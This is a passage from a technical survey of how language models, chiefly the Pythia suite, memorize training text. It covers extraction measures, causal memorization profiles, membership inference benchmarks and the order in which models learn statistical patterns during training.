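More recent work found signs of memorization much earlier in training. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, fitted a linear classifier to identify which of 128 sequences the finished model had memorized, which was half of them. The classifier used each sequence's loss at a single checkpoint and estimates of how training on that sequence or on other text would change the loss. For the 1B model at step 10,000, it was right 90.6 percent of the time, compared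 with 84.4 percent using only the loss. For the 6.9B model the figures were 88.3 and 77.3 percent.

These accuracies would be less impressive on ordinary training text, where memorized sequences are rare. If the classifier were right 90.6 percent of the time on both memorized and unmemorized sequences, about six in seven of the sequences it flagged as memorized would be false positives at the 12B model's memorization rate of 1.62 percent. An engineer with a short list of sensitive passages might accept that. But the team calls the classifier a proof of concept, and computing its inputs for the whole training set isn't feasible.

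### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

All these predictions treat a software licence, a list of numbers and a private email as the same kind of case. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, divided the memorized sequences of the deduplicated models into three classes:

- Recited text has at least six duplicates in the training data. Typical examples are licences, liturgy and web-page boilerplate.
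- Reconstructed text follows a repeating pattern or a rising sequence of numbers, so a model can work out the continuation from the prompt.
- Recollected text fits neither description. The model reproduces it although the exact wording is rare.

The deduplicated Pile still contains plenty of text that models recite, because EleutherAI removed only near-duplicate documents. The same passage can still appear in otherwise different documents, such as two programs that open with the same licence.

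Prashanth and colleagues chose the threshold of six duplicates by comparing the 12B model's perplexity on memorized and unmemorized sequences at each number of duplicates. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and it is lower when a model predicts the text better. The two groups' perplexities differed most at six duplicates. For heavily duplicated text they were almost identical, so perplexity no longer helped identify which sequences the model had memorized. Other small thresholds did no better in later tests.

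Recited text made up most of the memorized set at every size and checkpoint examined. Recollected text grew fastest as a share of that set, from 4.49 percent in the 70M model to 11.34 percent in the 12B model. Even in the 12B model, fewer than two in every thousand training sequences were recollected, but these are the most relevant to privacy because personal details seldom appear many times. The reconstructed share barely changed with size, so small models had evidently learned to continue simple patterns almost as well as large ones.

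The team also followed the 12B model through training. The amount of text it had memorized grew more slowly than the amount it had trained on. The recited share fell while the recollected share rose, and about 86 percent of the way through training, the reconstructed share suddenly increased. Prashanth and colleagues infer that repeated exposure to heavily duplicated text can't explain all the growth. That seems right, but some of the late growth in recollected text may come from the deduplicated model's second pass through its data, when it saw many rare passages again.

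To test whether the three classes were useful, the team tried to predict which sequences the model would memorize. They fitted a separate logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to each class. The inputs included the number of duplicates, the frequency of individual tokens, perplexity and compressibility. They compared the results with those from one regression for all the text, and from three regressions for groups that a computer search had chosen by compressibility and number of duplicates. The regressions for the three classes made more accurate and better-calibrated predictions than either alternative, except on recollected text, where they produced many false alarms.

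The fitted weights also differed between the classes. Extra copies raised the odds of memorization for rare text but made almost no difference for text above the threshold. Rare text was less likely to be memorized if it contained unusual tokens. Memorization was more likely when an unpredictable prompt was followed by a predictable continuation, presumably because an unusual opening identifies one particular passage. The prompt had no such effect for reconstructed text.

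The natural-language examples in the recollected class are often legal or liturgical. The team suspects that they are slight variants of common passages, such as another translation of the same verse. The exact token sequence may be rare even though close variants of it are common, so membership in this class doesn't show that the model memorized a text from one exposure.

*Guess or Recall?* (2025) trained convolutional networks to classify memorized text under alternative schemes. The networks scored 83.1 when the scheme merged reconstructed text with recollected text, and 78.9 when it merged reconstructed text with recited text. Recited text, which is heavily duplicated, seems easier to separate from the rest than recollected text.

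Eichin and colleagues suggest why recited text needs many copies. In their simulated updates, training on other text tended to undo what the model had learned of recited sequences, and further copies restored it. Recollected sequences were largely unaffected. The evidence comes from 32 sequences of each kind and an approximation of the missing optimizer state, so the explanation remains a hypothesis about the actual training runs.

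### Partial matches, sampling and other prompts

Much of the learning happens before a model can reproduce all 32 tokens exactly, so a strict exact-match threshold can make gradual learning look sudden and late. Eichin and colleagues found that the 1B model's top prediction at step 10,000 was already correct for more than 80 percent of the tokens in their memorized sequences, nearly twice the rate for the comparison text. If errors were independent, a model that was right 80 percent of the time would produce 32 correct tokens in a row only about once in 1,260 attempts, while one that was right 98 percent of the time would succeed in about half of its attempts.

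Some sequences are so close to the threshold for memorization that small numerical differences can change whether they count. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10 to 20 percent of the sequences they sampled from the memorized list, but *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) reports that two deduplicated Pythia models reproduced all 20,000 sequences in its sample.

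Sampled output calls for another measure. The probability that a model produces the exact continuation is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the true tokens:

p = Π p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

If a model has probability p of copying a passage exactly in one attempt, the chance of at least one exact copy in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) uses this approach on the Pythia models, with 10,000 examples from the Enron emails, a collection of company correspondence in the Pile. The models sampled each token from the 40 most likely. The study found this measure more reliable than greedy generation and checked the results against rates on text outside the training set. The rates for the Enron emails may not hold for the Pile as a whole.

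*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of memorized text that a greedy test misses. When prompted with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 13B produces the exact continuation with a probability of 0.143, so the chance of at least one exact copy in ten attempts is 79 percent. Greedy generation produces a slightly different continuation, so an exact-match count misses the passage.

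Cooper and colleagues then also counted near-copies, allowing up to five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in a 50-token continuation. Testing every possible near-copy is infeasible because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion continuations differ from the original in at most two places. Their method instead keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and adds up the probabilities of the near-copies among the final results, which gives a lower bound on the total probability of generating a near-copy.

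They applied it to 10,000 Wikipedia sequences from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, a later model in the OLMo family. For sampled output, they counted a sequence if the probability was at least 0.001.

| Method | Exact copies | Near-copies included |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampled output | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The broadest measure of memorization found four times as many sequences as the usual one. Memorization rates stayed near zero on Wikipedia text from after the model's training cutoff, so the broadest measure was not just counting predictable prose as memorized.

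For Pythia, the gap appears to depend on model size. On the Enron emails, Cooper and colleagues found that the share of the total probability that came from exact copies rose sharply as the models grew. An exact-match count would then understate memorization more in small models than in large ones, and part of the measured growth with size may be a change from near-copies to exact copies. Recall in the prediction study might also improve under a looser measure, if some of the sequences that small models "missed" differed from the original by as little as a comma. Both possibilities are worth testing on the whole Pile.

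The choice of prompt is another source of error. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, inserted, deleted, swapped and replaced tokens in the 32-token prompts of about 10,000 sequences from the public list of memorized text. They used a looser match, counting a sequence as memorized if more than half of the adjacent token pairs in the true continuation also appeared in the output. When they replaced 30 prompt tokens, the 12B model's score fell by 0.6 on memorized sequences and by 0.01 on the others. The others already scored low, and replacing 30 of 32 tokens removes nearly the whole prompt, so the comparison mainly confirms that recall depends on the opening words.

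Zhang and colleagues also report that about 79 percent of memorized sequences have low redundancy, meaning that few of their tokens are predictable from the others. The calculation looks doubtful. Redundancy is normally 1 − H/Hₘₐₓ, which lies between 0 and 1, where the entropy H measures how varied the tokens are. The paper's formula has the wrong sign, so redundancy rises with variety. The reported averages of 4.15 to 4.45 are too high for either version but plausible as entropies in bits, which cannot exceed 5 for a 32-token prompt. If they are entropies, the "low-redundancy" sequences are the repetitive ones, the reverse of what the paper claims.

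### From a count to a cause

If a model reproduces a long and distinctive passage word for word, it must have stored that passage in its weights in some form, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues. This argument fails for text that a model could produce without training on it, such as number patterns, so comparison with unseen text is important. These distinctions now have legal consequences, and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) notes that litigants often cite this research without checking whether their evidence came from a valid extraction procedure or supports their claim.

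A failed extraction is much weaker evidence, because the text may still be recoverable in another way. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro switched off 396 of the 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of each layer, in the deduplicated 2.8B model. The model then reproduced only 2,875 of the 20,000 sampled sequences it had previously reproduced from 32-token prompts, while its predictions on a standard set of Wikipedia articles improved slightly. They warn that this does not guarantee privacy, since sampling, longer prompts or a deliberate attack might still recover the text.

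Prashanth and colleagues argue that Pythia's fixed data order permits causal claims about model size. That is reasonable for the broad increase in memorized text from 70M to 12B parameters, but less secure for small differences between neighbouring sizes, because depth or learning rate may also contribute and the original suite has only one run of each model.

Counting memorized passages does not show why a model reproduces a particular one. Heavily duplicated text is more likely to be formulaic, so it is hard to tell whether a model reproduces it because the training data had many copies or because the wording is predictable. To measure the effect of one exposure to a passage, a researcher would need two versions of the same model, trained with and without that exposure. Training a second 12B model for every passage is impractical, so researchers have estimated the difference from the known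 data order, or inserted new sequences into the training text and resumed training from a checkpoint.

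## Estimating what seeing a text once does to a model

The effect of training on a passage is the difference between how well a model predicts it and how well the same model would have predicted it without that training. EleutherAI trained each original model only once, which gives only the first value. Counting 32-extractable sequences in effect assumes that the second value is zero.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, estimated the missing value for Pythia with a method from econometrics. They define the memorization of a sequence at checkpoint c as

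memorization = Y(c; g) − Y(c; ∞)

Here Y(c; g) is the log-probability that the checkpoint assigns to the sequence after training on it at step g. Y(c; ∞) is the log-probability the checkpoint would have assigned if the model had never trained on the sequence.

Researchers had tried other ways to estimate what seeing a sequence does to a model. One is to train many models, some with the sequence and some without, and compare the two groups' averages. This is expensive, and the result describes a type of model rather than one particular model. Another is to use influence functions, which approximate how the final weights would shift if one example were missing. The approximation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached the bottom of the bowl, and neither is true of large language models. Lesci and colleagues estimated the average effect on all the sequences that a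 model trained on at about the same time, rather than the effect on a single sequence.

### Difference in differences

The simplest estimate compares sequences the model has trained on with held-out text, in this case the Pile's validation set. That works only if the two are alike, and for the deduplicated models they aren't quite, because EleutherAI removed near-duplicates from the training text but not from the validation set. The difference-in-differences method allows for such a gap by comparing how much each group improved:

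τ(g, c) = [Ȳ(c) − Ȳ(g − 1)] for the trained group − [Ȳ(c) − Ȳ(g − 1)] for the held-out group

Ȳ is a group's average log-probability, and g − 1 is the last checkpoint before the model trained on the first group. The held-out group's improvement is an estimate of how much the first group would have improved if the model had not trained on it.

In this invented example, the trained group consists of sequences from the thousand batches between steps 40,000 and 41,000:

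| Average log-probability per sequence | Step 40,000 | Step 41,000 | Step 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained group | −4,810 | −4,780 | −4,762 |
| Held-out group | −4,900 | −4,890 | −4,860 |

By step 41,000 the trained group has gained 30 and the held-out group 10, so the estimated effect of training is 20. Over 2,048 tokens, that makes each correct token about 1 percent more probable on average. By step 60,000 the gains are 48 and 40, and the estimated effect has shrunk to 8. The groups differ by 110 at step 41,000, but 90 of that difference existed before the model trained on any of the text.

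The method also reduces noise. Some sequences are much harder to predict than others, but a sequence's difficulty changes little between checkpoints, so it mostly cancels out. Suppose log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 800 across sequences, with 100 sequences in the trained group and 2,000 in the held-out group. The standard error of the plain comparison is about 82. If each sequence's values at the two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.999, the standard error of the difference in differences is about 4, so an effect of 20 is easy to detect.

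The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is that training on a text has no effect before it happens, which is safe here. The second is parallel trends: without training on its sequences, the trained group would have improved on average as much as the held-out group did. This is weaker than requiring the groups to be alike, but it can still fail. If the held-out set contained more program code, and the model was improving quickly at code, the held-out group would improve too fast and the estimate would be too low. Near-copies could also make the estimate too low, because a held-out document may have one in the training text, whereas deduplication has removed most near-copies of the training documents. Trends that are parallel in log-probability may not be parallel in another measure, such as the share of tokens predicted correctly.

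Because Pythia's data order is known, researchers can use text the model has not yet trained on as a stricter control than the validation set. That text comes from the same shuffled collection as the text the model has already trained on, so the two should differ only by chance.

### Memorization profiles of six models

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the deduplicated models with 70M, 160M, 410M, 1.4B, 6.9B and 12B parameters. They left out the 2.8B model because its checkpoints did not seem to match the published data order, and later evidence supports this suspicion. The main analysis uses checkpoints from every 1,000 steps between step 0 and step 95,000, all within the first pass through the data.

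The team sampled 2,000 validation sequences and 14,300 training sequences, 100 from every 1,000 steps of the run. About 9,500 of the training sequences come from the first 95,000 steps. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the team treated all the sequences between two checkpoints as if the model had trained on them at the same moment. Some of the effect may therefore have faded before the first measurement.

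A memorization profile is the grid of estimates for every group at every later checkpoint. In all the models, the immediate effect was stronger early in training than late, and it rose and fell with the learning rate. How long the effect lasted depended on model size. The 70M model retained nothing measurable at later checkpoints, while larger models retained more. On average, the effect levelled off about 25,000 steps after exposure.

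At step 95,000, the effect was strongest for the most recent groups and no longer statistically significant for many older ones. Lesci and colleagues take this to mean that the model had forgotten many of those texts. But each group had only 100 sequences, so a small remaining effect could easily go undetected, and averaging over many groups did reveal lasting effects in the larger models. The effect was stronger for recent text partly because, for groups from the last 25,000 steps, it had not yet had time to fade to its usual level.

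The team suggests that the learning rate explains the pattern. When the rate is high, each update changes the weights a lot, which records new text strongly but also overwrites old text. Smaller updates towards the end of training record less and erase less. This is plausible, but researchers can't confirm it with the Pythia models. Every model's learning rate fell steadily after a short warm-up, so they can't separate the effect of a sequence's position from the effect of the rate. A run with a constant learning rate would help separate them.

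The profiles had similar shapes across model sizes. The 410M model's profile predicted the 12B model's well, but those of the 70M and 160M models were less useful. Lesci and colleagues recommend early placement in training for text that a model should not memorize. They note that this conflicts with the Pythia paper, in which Biderman and colleagues found no effect of position, and attribute the disagreement to the different measures and statistics. Their results support that explanation, because most of the immediate effect in the 410M model disappeared when they replaced log-probability with the share of tokens predicted correctly. An effect that small would seldom turn an incomplete recitation into a perfect one. Early placement probably weakens memorization without reliably preventing verbatim recall.

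An average also doesn't show the extremes. A mean gain of 20 across a hundred sequences could come from each gaining 20, or from one gaining 2,000 while the other 99 gained nothing. The second case matters far more for privacy.

### Splitting a loss change into three factors

To find out why some sequences stay in a model and others fade, Eichin and colleagues broke down the change that a single update makes to the loss on a sequence x. The update is a sum of parts: one from each training sequence in the batch, one from the running average of earlier gradients, and one from weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. For each part u,

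change in loss on x = −‖Φ(x)‖ · ‖u‖ · cos(Φ(x), u)

Φ(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. Its length is the sensitivity, which measures how strongly the loss on x changes when the weights move. The vector u is one part of the update, and its length is the size of that part. The cosine is the alignment between Φ(x) and u, which is positive when u lowers the loss on x. With a sensitivity of 2 and an update size of 0.01, an alignment of 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.006, while an alignment of −0.1 raises it by 0.002. The contributions of all the parts add up exactly to the total change in the loss on x.

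Reconstructing Pythia's training exactly would require all 143,000 updates, but only the checkpoints are public, most of them without optimizer states. The team therefore simulated one update at each checkpoint it examined. It took 1,024 sequences from the end of the training text, added the sequences under study, and calculated the update that this batch would produce. It left out the running average of gradients and estimated the average of squared gradients from 256 other sequences. The results estimate the effect of training on a sequence at a given checkpoint, which may differ from the effect in the real run.

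The team compared four groups of 32 sequences. Two groups, one recited and one recollected, came from EleutherAI's list of 32-extractable sequences. The other two were controls with similar numbers of copies but no successful extraction. The team excluded most code and repetitive patterns.

Memorized sequences were more aligned with their own updates, averaging 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences and about 0.25 for recollected ones, compared with about 0.18 for the controls. The same exposure therefore had a larger effect on the sequences that the models eventually memorized. Alignment is below 1 even for a sequence's own update because Adam rescales each component of the gradient by its recent size.

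The rest of the batch also affected the groups differently. Training on other text helped the recited sequences until step 128, but harmed them increasingly from step 256 onwards, mainly in the lowest layers. Weight decay had a similar effect. Eichin and colleagues attribute recited text's need for many copies to this damage. They conclude that recollected text, whose alignment with other text stayed near zero, occupies directions in the weights that other updates rarely disturb.

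Their claim that much memorization happens very early is less secure. In the 1B model, the loss on recited sequences had diverged from the loss on controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected sequences had done so by step 1,000. But a thousand steps cover only about 1 percent of the first pass through the deduplicated text. A sequence with one copy therefore had about a 1 percent chance of having appeared by then, and a sequence with five copies, the maximum for a recollected sequence, had about a 5 percent chance. Even at step 10,000, when most tokens in the memorized sequences were already correct, those chances were about 10 and 41 percent.

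For recollected text, most of the early separation can't come from training on those exact sequences. The wording may be easier to predict, or the model may have trained on close variants. Early memorization is more plausible for recited text, since a passage with a thousand copies would have appeared two or three times by step 256. The same caution applies to the finding that memorization develops alongside basic grammar, which the team measured with pairs of correct and incorrect sentences.

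The team also tried to remove the memorized text. It ranked the 1B model's weights, excluding the embeddings, by how much they had contributed to learning the 64 memorized sequences, and set the top 0.002 percent, about 16,000 weights, to zero. The model could then reproduce none of the sequences, and its loss on the control text hardly changed. Switching off one attention head in the first layer left only 6 sequences extractable but raised the loss on the control text by about 0.25. That head may help the model use the prompt in general rather than store any particular passage. The team found no single head with the same effect in models of 1.4B parameters or more.

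The "memorized" groups include some sequences that the models could not reproduce on the team's own hardware. If numerical differences gave each token an independent 0.5 percent chance of changing, about 15 percent of 32-token continuations would contain at least one changed token, which is close to the share the team could not reproduce.

Tirumala and colleagues reported in *Memorization without overfitting* (2022) that larger models memorize faster and forget less. Eichin and colleagues' Pythia results support the second claim, since other text and weight decay did less damage to recited sequences in larger models. Eichin and colleagues say their results contradict the first claim, but they mention this in only a single clause and report no dedicated test. The answer may depend on how speed is measured. Lesci and colleagues measured the gain from one round of exposure and found stronger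 memorization in larger models, which is closer to what Tirumala and colleagues reported.

### Can anyone tell whether a text was in the training data?

In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular text, which is the reverse of the causal question. A reliable method would help people check whether a model's training text included private data, copyrighted works or leaked test questions. Researchers call texts from the training data "members" and all others "non-members".

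Pythia became a standard test bed for membership inference attacks because outsiders know which text each model trained on and have a held-out set from the same collection, so they can check an attack's results. They can also repeat the attack across model sizes and checkpoints. Researchers still use Pythia this way. *ReproMIA* (2026) tests a new attack on five Pythia models with MIMIR, a benchmark built from the Pile.

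*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIMIR and tested five attacks on the Pythia models. The simplest predicts that a text was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. Two others adjust that loss for the text's difficulty, one by subtracting a second model's loss and the other by dividing by the text's compressed size. A fourth compares the text with slightly altered versions of itself, and the fifth uses only the least probable tokens.

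The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. On a mixture of text from the whole Pile, the best attack reached 0.511 against the deduplicated 70M model and 0.558 against the 12B model. GitHub code was the only source on which any attack exceeded 0.6.

Such weak results are compatible with a real effect of training. In the invented example above, the model assigned trained sequences a log-probability 20 higher than it otherwise would have, while sequences differed from each other with a standard deviation of 800. If the values follow a bell curve, the AUC of the loss attack is

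AUC = Φ(20 / (800 · √2)) ≈ 0.507

where Φ is now the cumulative normal distribution. Averages over thousands of texts can reveal an effect that is almost useless for judging one.

Duan and colleagues point to the size of the training set and the small number of passes through it. For each Pythia checkpoint, they sampled members from the preceding 100 training steps, so that recency would not distort the comparison. The attacks performed near chance at first, improved sharply over the first few thousand steps and then gradually declined. The researchers suggest that a model overfits while it has trained on little text and generalizes better later. In another set of models, trained for several epochs, attack success rose with the number of epochs.

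The deduplicated 2.8B model was the exception. Its results were near chance throughout, and the team couldn't explain why. If that model trained on the standard Pile, as the order test suggests, the supposedly recent members were not recent, and the model may not have trained on some of them yet.

The distinction between members and non-members is also unclear. About a third of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia text also occurred in the training data, as did about three quarters of those in the held-out GitHub code. Light edits also make members harder to detect. The team replaced 5 percent of the tokens in member texts with words of similar meaning and set the threshold so that each attack flagged 10 percent of true non-members. The loss and reference-model attacks then flagged only 2.3 to 8.2 percent of the edited texts, though a privacy auditor would still want to know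 about most of them.

### How different texts can fake success

An attack can score well without detecting any effect of training if members and non-members differ in some other way. Duan and colleagues showed this by keeping only non-members that shared at most 20 percent of their seven-word sequences with the training data. The table gives the highest AUC among the five attacks on the deduplicated 12B model.

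| Text | All non-members | Non-members with little overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.579 | 0.677 |
| GitHub code | 0.690 | 0.908 |
| Medical papers | 0.559 | 0.792 |
| Web pages | 0.582 | 0.644 |
| Scientific preprints | 0.555 | 0.787 |

The model and the attacks were the same in both columns, and only the non-members differed. The filter had selected non-members unlike the training text, which are harder for a model to predict. Choosing non-members by date has a similar effect. When the non-members were Wikipedia articles from August 2023 or later, the best AUC against the 12B model rose from 0.579 to 0.796, because newer articles contain new names and subjects.

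A blind test exposes the problem by classifying the texts without using the model. WikiMIA, another common benchmark, compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from 2023 onwards. According to *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a classifier that only counted words identified 94.7 percent of the members while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the non-members, a better result than the best published attack.

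Deduplication can introduce subtler differences. If two near-identical rare documents both land in the training set, deduplication removes one of them. If both land in the held-out set, and the researcher only compares held-out text with training text, both remain. The held-out set then contains more such pairs. Deduplicating the whole collection before splitting it would avoid this, but it's too late to do that for Pythia.

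High scores on these benchmarks should therefore be compared with those of a blind method. In *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024), the best attack on the 2.8B model reached an AUC of 0.85 on GitHub code, while a blind method reached 0.79. The attack may still have detected a real effect of training on the text, since at a false-positive rate of 1 percent it identified up to 60 percent of the members and the blind method identified none. *AttenMIA* (2026) reports near-perfect curves for the 1.4B model on preprints and mathematics problems, where the attacks of Duan and colleagues performed close to chance. Results this strong should be tested on text without such differences between members and non-members before anyone treats them as evidence about memorization.

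One remedy is to adjust for the differences. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) uses a word-counting classifier to estimate each text's propensity score, the probability that it is a member based only on its words, and uses these scores to correct the evaluation. This corrects only for differences the classifier can detect.

### Cleaner and stronger tests

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using Pythia's data order. They attacked the deduplicated models at step 97,000, with text from before that step as members and text from after it as non-members. Because EleutherAI had shuffled the text, the two groups should be alike, and four blind classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505. None of the six published attacks tested had an AUC significantly above 0.5 at any of five model sizes from 70M to 2.8B. With standard errors of about 0.013, the test could have missed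 an AUC of 0.52.

In this design, the non-members must come from before about step 98,700, when the second pass through the deduplicated text begins. The paper's main description of the sampling gives no such limit. If the sample ran to the end of training, about 96 percent of the supposed non-members would come from documents the model had already trained on. Every attack would then fail regardless of what the model had retained, and the blind classifiers wouldn't reveal the mistake. The 2.8B results are doubtful in any case because it is uncertain which text that model was trained on. The team also tested OLMo 7B at a checkpoint 88 percent of the way through its first pass, where this problem doesn't arise, and reports no statistically significant success for existing attacks on the benchmark.

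These attacks all use little compute, so they may have failed because the methods are weak. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested LiRA, an attack that needs much more compute. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, then checks which group's losses the target model's loss resembles more. This estimates the missing counterfactual by experiment, which nobody has done at Pythia's full scale. The team trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text, and typically used 128 reference models for an attack.

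LiRA clearly beat chance, but its highest AUC in ordinary one-epoch training was 0.699, for an 85M model. A model of about 1 billion parameters gave only 0.553. Repetition raised the AUC considerably, from 0.620 to 0.744, when a 44M model trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. These models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Pythia's 12B model had about 25, but the 1.4B model had more than 200, so a single text may well have less effect on the smaller Pythia models.

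The attack also identified text from late in training more easily, in line with the recency effect in Pythia's memorization profiles. But the model was still very unlikely to reproduce the text that LiRA could identify. Of the 1,000 sequences with the highest scores, 713 were members of the training set, and an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts to have a 90 percent chance of extracting even the easiest of them.

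Pooling many texts can make a faint effect detectable. In the order test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, a correlation of 0.01 between the probability a model gives each text and the text's position in training would be less than half a standard error from zero with 2,000 texts, but ten standard errors from zero with a million. The team tested more than 40 models that other developers had made by further training Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the probability of getting such a strong correlation by chance was at most about one in 100 million.

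Sometimes a text is enough to identify the model that produced it. A few hundred tokens can suffice if the original developer can repeat the last part of training on reshuffled data for comparison. Without retraining, the test needs several hundred thousand tokens.

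## Following knowledge and skills through training

In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues tracked the models' accuracy at arithmetic and trivia from checkpoint to checkpoint. Earlier studies had found that finished models answer questions more accurately when the questions involve common numbers or well-known people, but those studies lacked the checkpoints needed to determine when in training this difference appears.

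### Common and rare numbers

Biderman and colleagues gave the deduplicated models addition and multiplication prompts such as "Q: What is 23 times 7? A:". The first number, or operand, ran from 0 to 99 and the second from 1 to 50. For each first operand, they averaged accuracy over all 50 second operands and counted how often the first operand had occurred in the text the checkpoint had trained on. Some prompts began with up to 16 solved examples, called shots, that used other digits.

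The trivia questions came from TriviaQA, a public question set, and each prompt included four example questions with their answers. For each test question, the team counted how often the main people, places or things in the question and its answer appeared together in one training sequence. They marked a model's answer correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one.

For multiplication, the team also subtracted the accuracy on the least frequent tenth of the operands from the accuracy on the most frequent tenth. Each tenth is ten numbers, or 500 prompts. The table gives this gap in percentage points with four shots.

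| Step | 160M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

Biderman and colleagues describe a "significant phase change" after step 65,000, when models with at least 2.8B parameters start to show a link between accuracy and frequency that earlier checkpoints lacked. These figures don't support that description. The 12B model's gap had already reached 47.0 points by step 65,000, more than 60 percent of its final value, and its largest rise came just before that step. The 2.8B model fits the description better, since its gap stayed flat between steps 39,000 and 65,000 and then nearly doubled. But that gap was already 34.4 points at step 65,000, and the model was probably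 trained on a different version of the text from the one the team counted.

### Why a weak model shows no gap

The small gaps in the 160M and 1B columns are a floor effect and don't show that frequency is unimportant in small models. The gap can't be larger than the accuracy on common operands, which is close to zero for a model that gets nearly every product wrong. Biderman and colleagues note that the smaller models rarely answered correctly even with 16 shots.

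At the end of training, for example, the 2.8B model's gap was 66.0 points with four examples in the prompt and 4.0 with none. The weights and the training text were the same in both tests, so the second gap was most likely small because the model could not do the task without examples.

The floor also makes it hard to interpret a growing gap. Suppose, as an invented example, that being common always multiplies a number's odds of a correct answer by 20, at every stage of training:

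| Accuracy on rare operands | Accuracy on common operands | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 1.9 |
| 5% | 51.3% | 46.3 |
| 20% | 83.3% | 63.3 |
| 60% | 96.8% | 36.8 |

Common numbers have a constant advantage here, yet the gap grows from almost nothing to 63 points and then shrinks as the model masters the task. Much of the rise in the 12B column could also come from the model learning to multiply. Biderman and colleagues call the correlation an emergent property of larger models, but a floor effect would produce the same table. Comparing odds instead of percentage points would help distinguish these explanations, except where a model gets almost nothing right.

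### Word frequencies first, longer patterns later

No model can answer questions during the first thousand training steps, so testing with questions reveals little about this period. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) studied it with artificial text in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They counted how often each token and each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in the Pile, then generated one set of random sequences that matched the single-token frequencies and another that matched the pair frequencies. A checkpoint predicts these sequences well only if its predictions stay close to the same frequencies.

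The loss on both sets fell steeply and reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for the single-token text than for the pair text. It then rose until about step 1,024, presumably because the models had begun to predict longer patterns that the artificial text doesn't contain. Only the rerun's early checkpoints show this dip.

After step 1,024 the loss fell again. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the cause is in-context learning, in which the model uses the earlier part of a sequence to predict the later part. This could let it estimate the frequencies of a random text from the tokens it has already processed. By step 1,000, the 12B model's predictions for the single-token text improved somewhat over the course of a sequence, which is consistent with this explanation. For the pair text, this improvement appeared only after step 8,000, well after the loss had started to fall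 again, so in-context learning may not be the whole explanation.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same order in ordinary sentences. They compared the probability that each of 1,418 checkpoints, including Pythia models from 14M to 12B, gave to a word with the word's n-gram probability, which is how often it follows the previous n − 1 words in the training text. The match with single-word frequency peaked first, followed by the match with two-word sequences, and so on up to five-word sequences. Mamba and RWKV, two architectures other than the transformer, showed the same pattern. As training went on, the larger models' probabilities moved further away from those based on short sequences.

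Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context together accounted for up to 98 percent of the variation in the models' word probabilities. This doesn't mean the models only count n-grams, because the remaining few percent could include much of what makes a large model useful. The test words came from single sentences, so the test barely measured skills that depend on a long passage, and most of the variation in probability comes from some words being more common than others.

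The models also learn some grammar early. According to *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), the 1.4B model's preference for normal adjective order ("big red car" over "red big car") had settled after about 2,000 batches, or 1.4 percent of training. By the end of training, larger models preferred this order more strongly.

"Simple before complex" may still be the wrong summary. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar and found that the models learned the most abstract, global regularities first. The models over-generalized from these at the start, and more local dependencies limited this later. These findings are partly compatible with the n-gram results, because a word's overall frequency is also a global property of a text. But a pattern can be abstract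 without being long, and n-gram tests measure only length.

### Sudden changes inside a smooth curve

The average loss of a language model falls smoothly, roughly as a power law. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked at the loss on individual tokens in their contexts, in more than 110 training runs of their own with up to 6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. For most of training, the loss on a given token stayed nearly level. It fell within a fairly short interval, which the team described with an S-shaped curve:

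loss on token i at step a ≈ final level + Δᵢ · [1 − σ(λᵢ(a − τᵢ))]

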